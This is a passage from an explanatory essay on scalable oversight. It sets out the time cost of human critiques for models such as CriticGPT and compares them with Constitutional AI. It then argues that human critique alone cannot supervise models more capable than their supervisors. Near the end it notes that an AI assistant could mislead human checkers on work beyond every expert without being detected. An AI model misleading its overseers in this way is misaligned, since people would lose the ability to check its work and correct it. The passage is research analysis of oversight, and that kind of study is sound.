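This saves a lot of human time, because the same list of principles can apply to millions of answers. But it isn't evidence that human critiques can do the same. Someone using CriticGPT can delete an invented bug before it affects training, whereas in Constitutional AI nobody has to check each critique. As Jain and colleagues note, people still have to write the principles. A model can't learn from them that a particular user wanted names instead of addresses, and they don't help if the model fails to recognise when an answer breaks them.

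### Too little judgement or too weak

If the problem is that human judgement is scarce, correction in words can help, but the saving is smaller than it first appears. Someone has to find the errors before anyone can write critiques of them. The total time is

T = n · a + k · w,

where n is the number of outputs people inspect, a is the time to inspect one, k is the number of critiques and w is the time to write one.

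In the earlier example of a million wrong queries, writing one critique for each of the 1,000 kinds of error takes 100 hours. If each query takes a minute to inspect, inspecting all of them takes another 16,667 hours. Inspecting a random 1% takes 167 hours, but an error that occurs in one query out of 10,000 has a 37% chance of not appearing in the sample.

Critiques therefore save the most time when errors are common, easy to recognise and similar to one another. When errors are rare, people need a better way to choose which outputs to inspect. Automatic critics could help. McAleese and colleagues found that reviewers were more likely to catch a problem when they started with the answers for which CriticGPT's critiques had scored highest. It seems fair to call ILF a weak version of scalable oversight in this sense.

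If scalable oversight means supervising a model more capable than the supervisor, ILF alone doesn't provide it, because writing a critique lets people report more of what they have noticed without helping them notice more. An AI assistant can help them notice more, and the fact-checking results show that people and AI together can outperform either alone. But researchers could measure this only because they had reliable answers to compare with. Nobody has such answers for work that is beyond every human expert, so it would be hard to tell whether the assistant was helping or misleading people.

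People still know what they want better than any model does. Jain and colleagues point out that people are by definition more accurate than AI on questions about human preferences. This knowledge doesn't always help them check an answer, though. The shop manager wants the correct total, but she can't tell from that whether $150 is correct.
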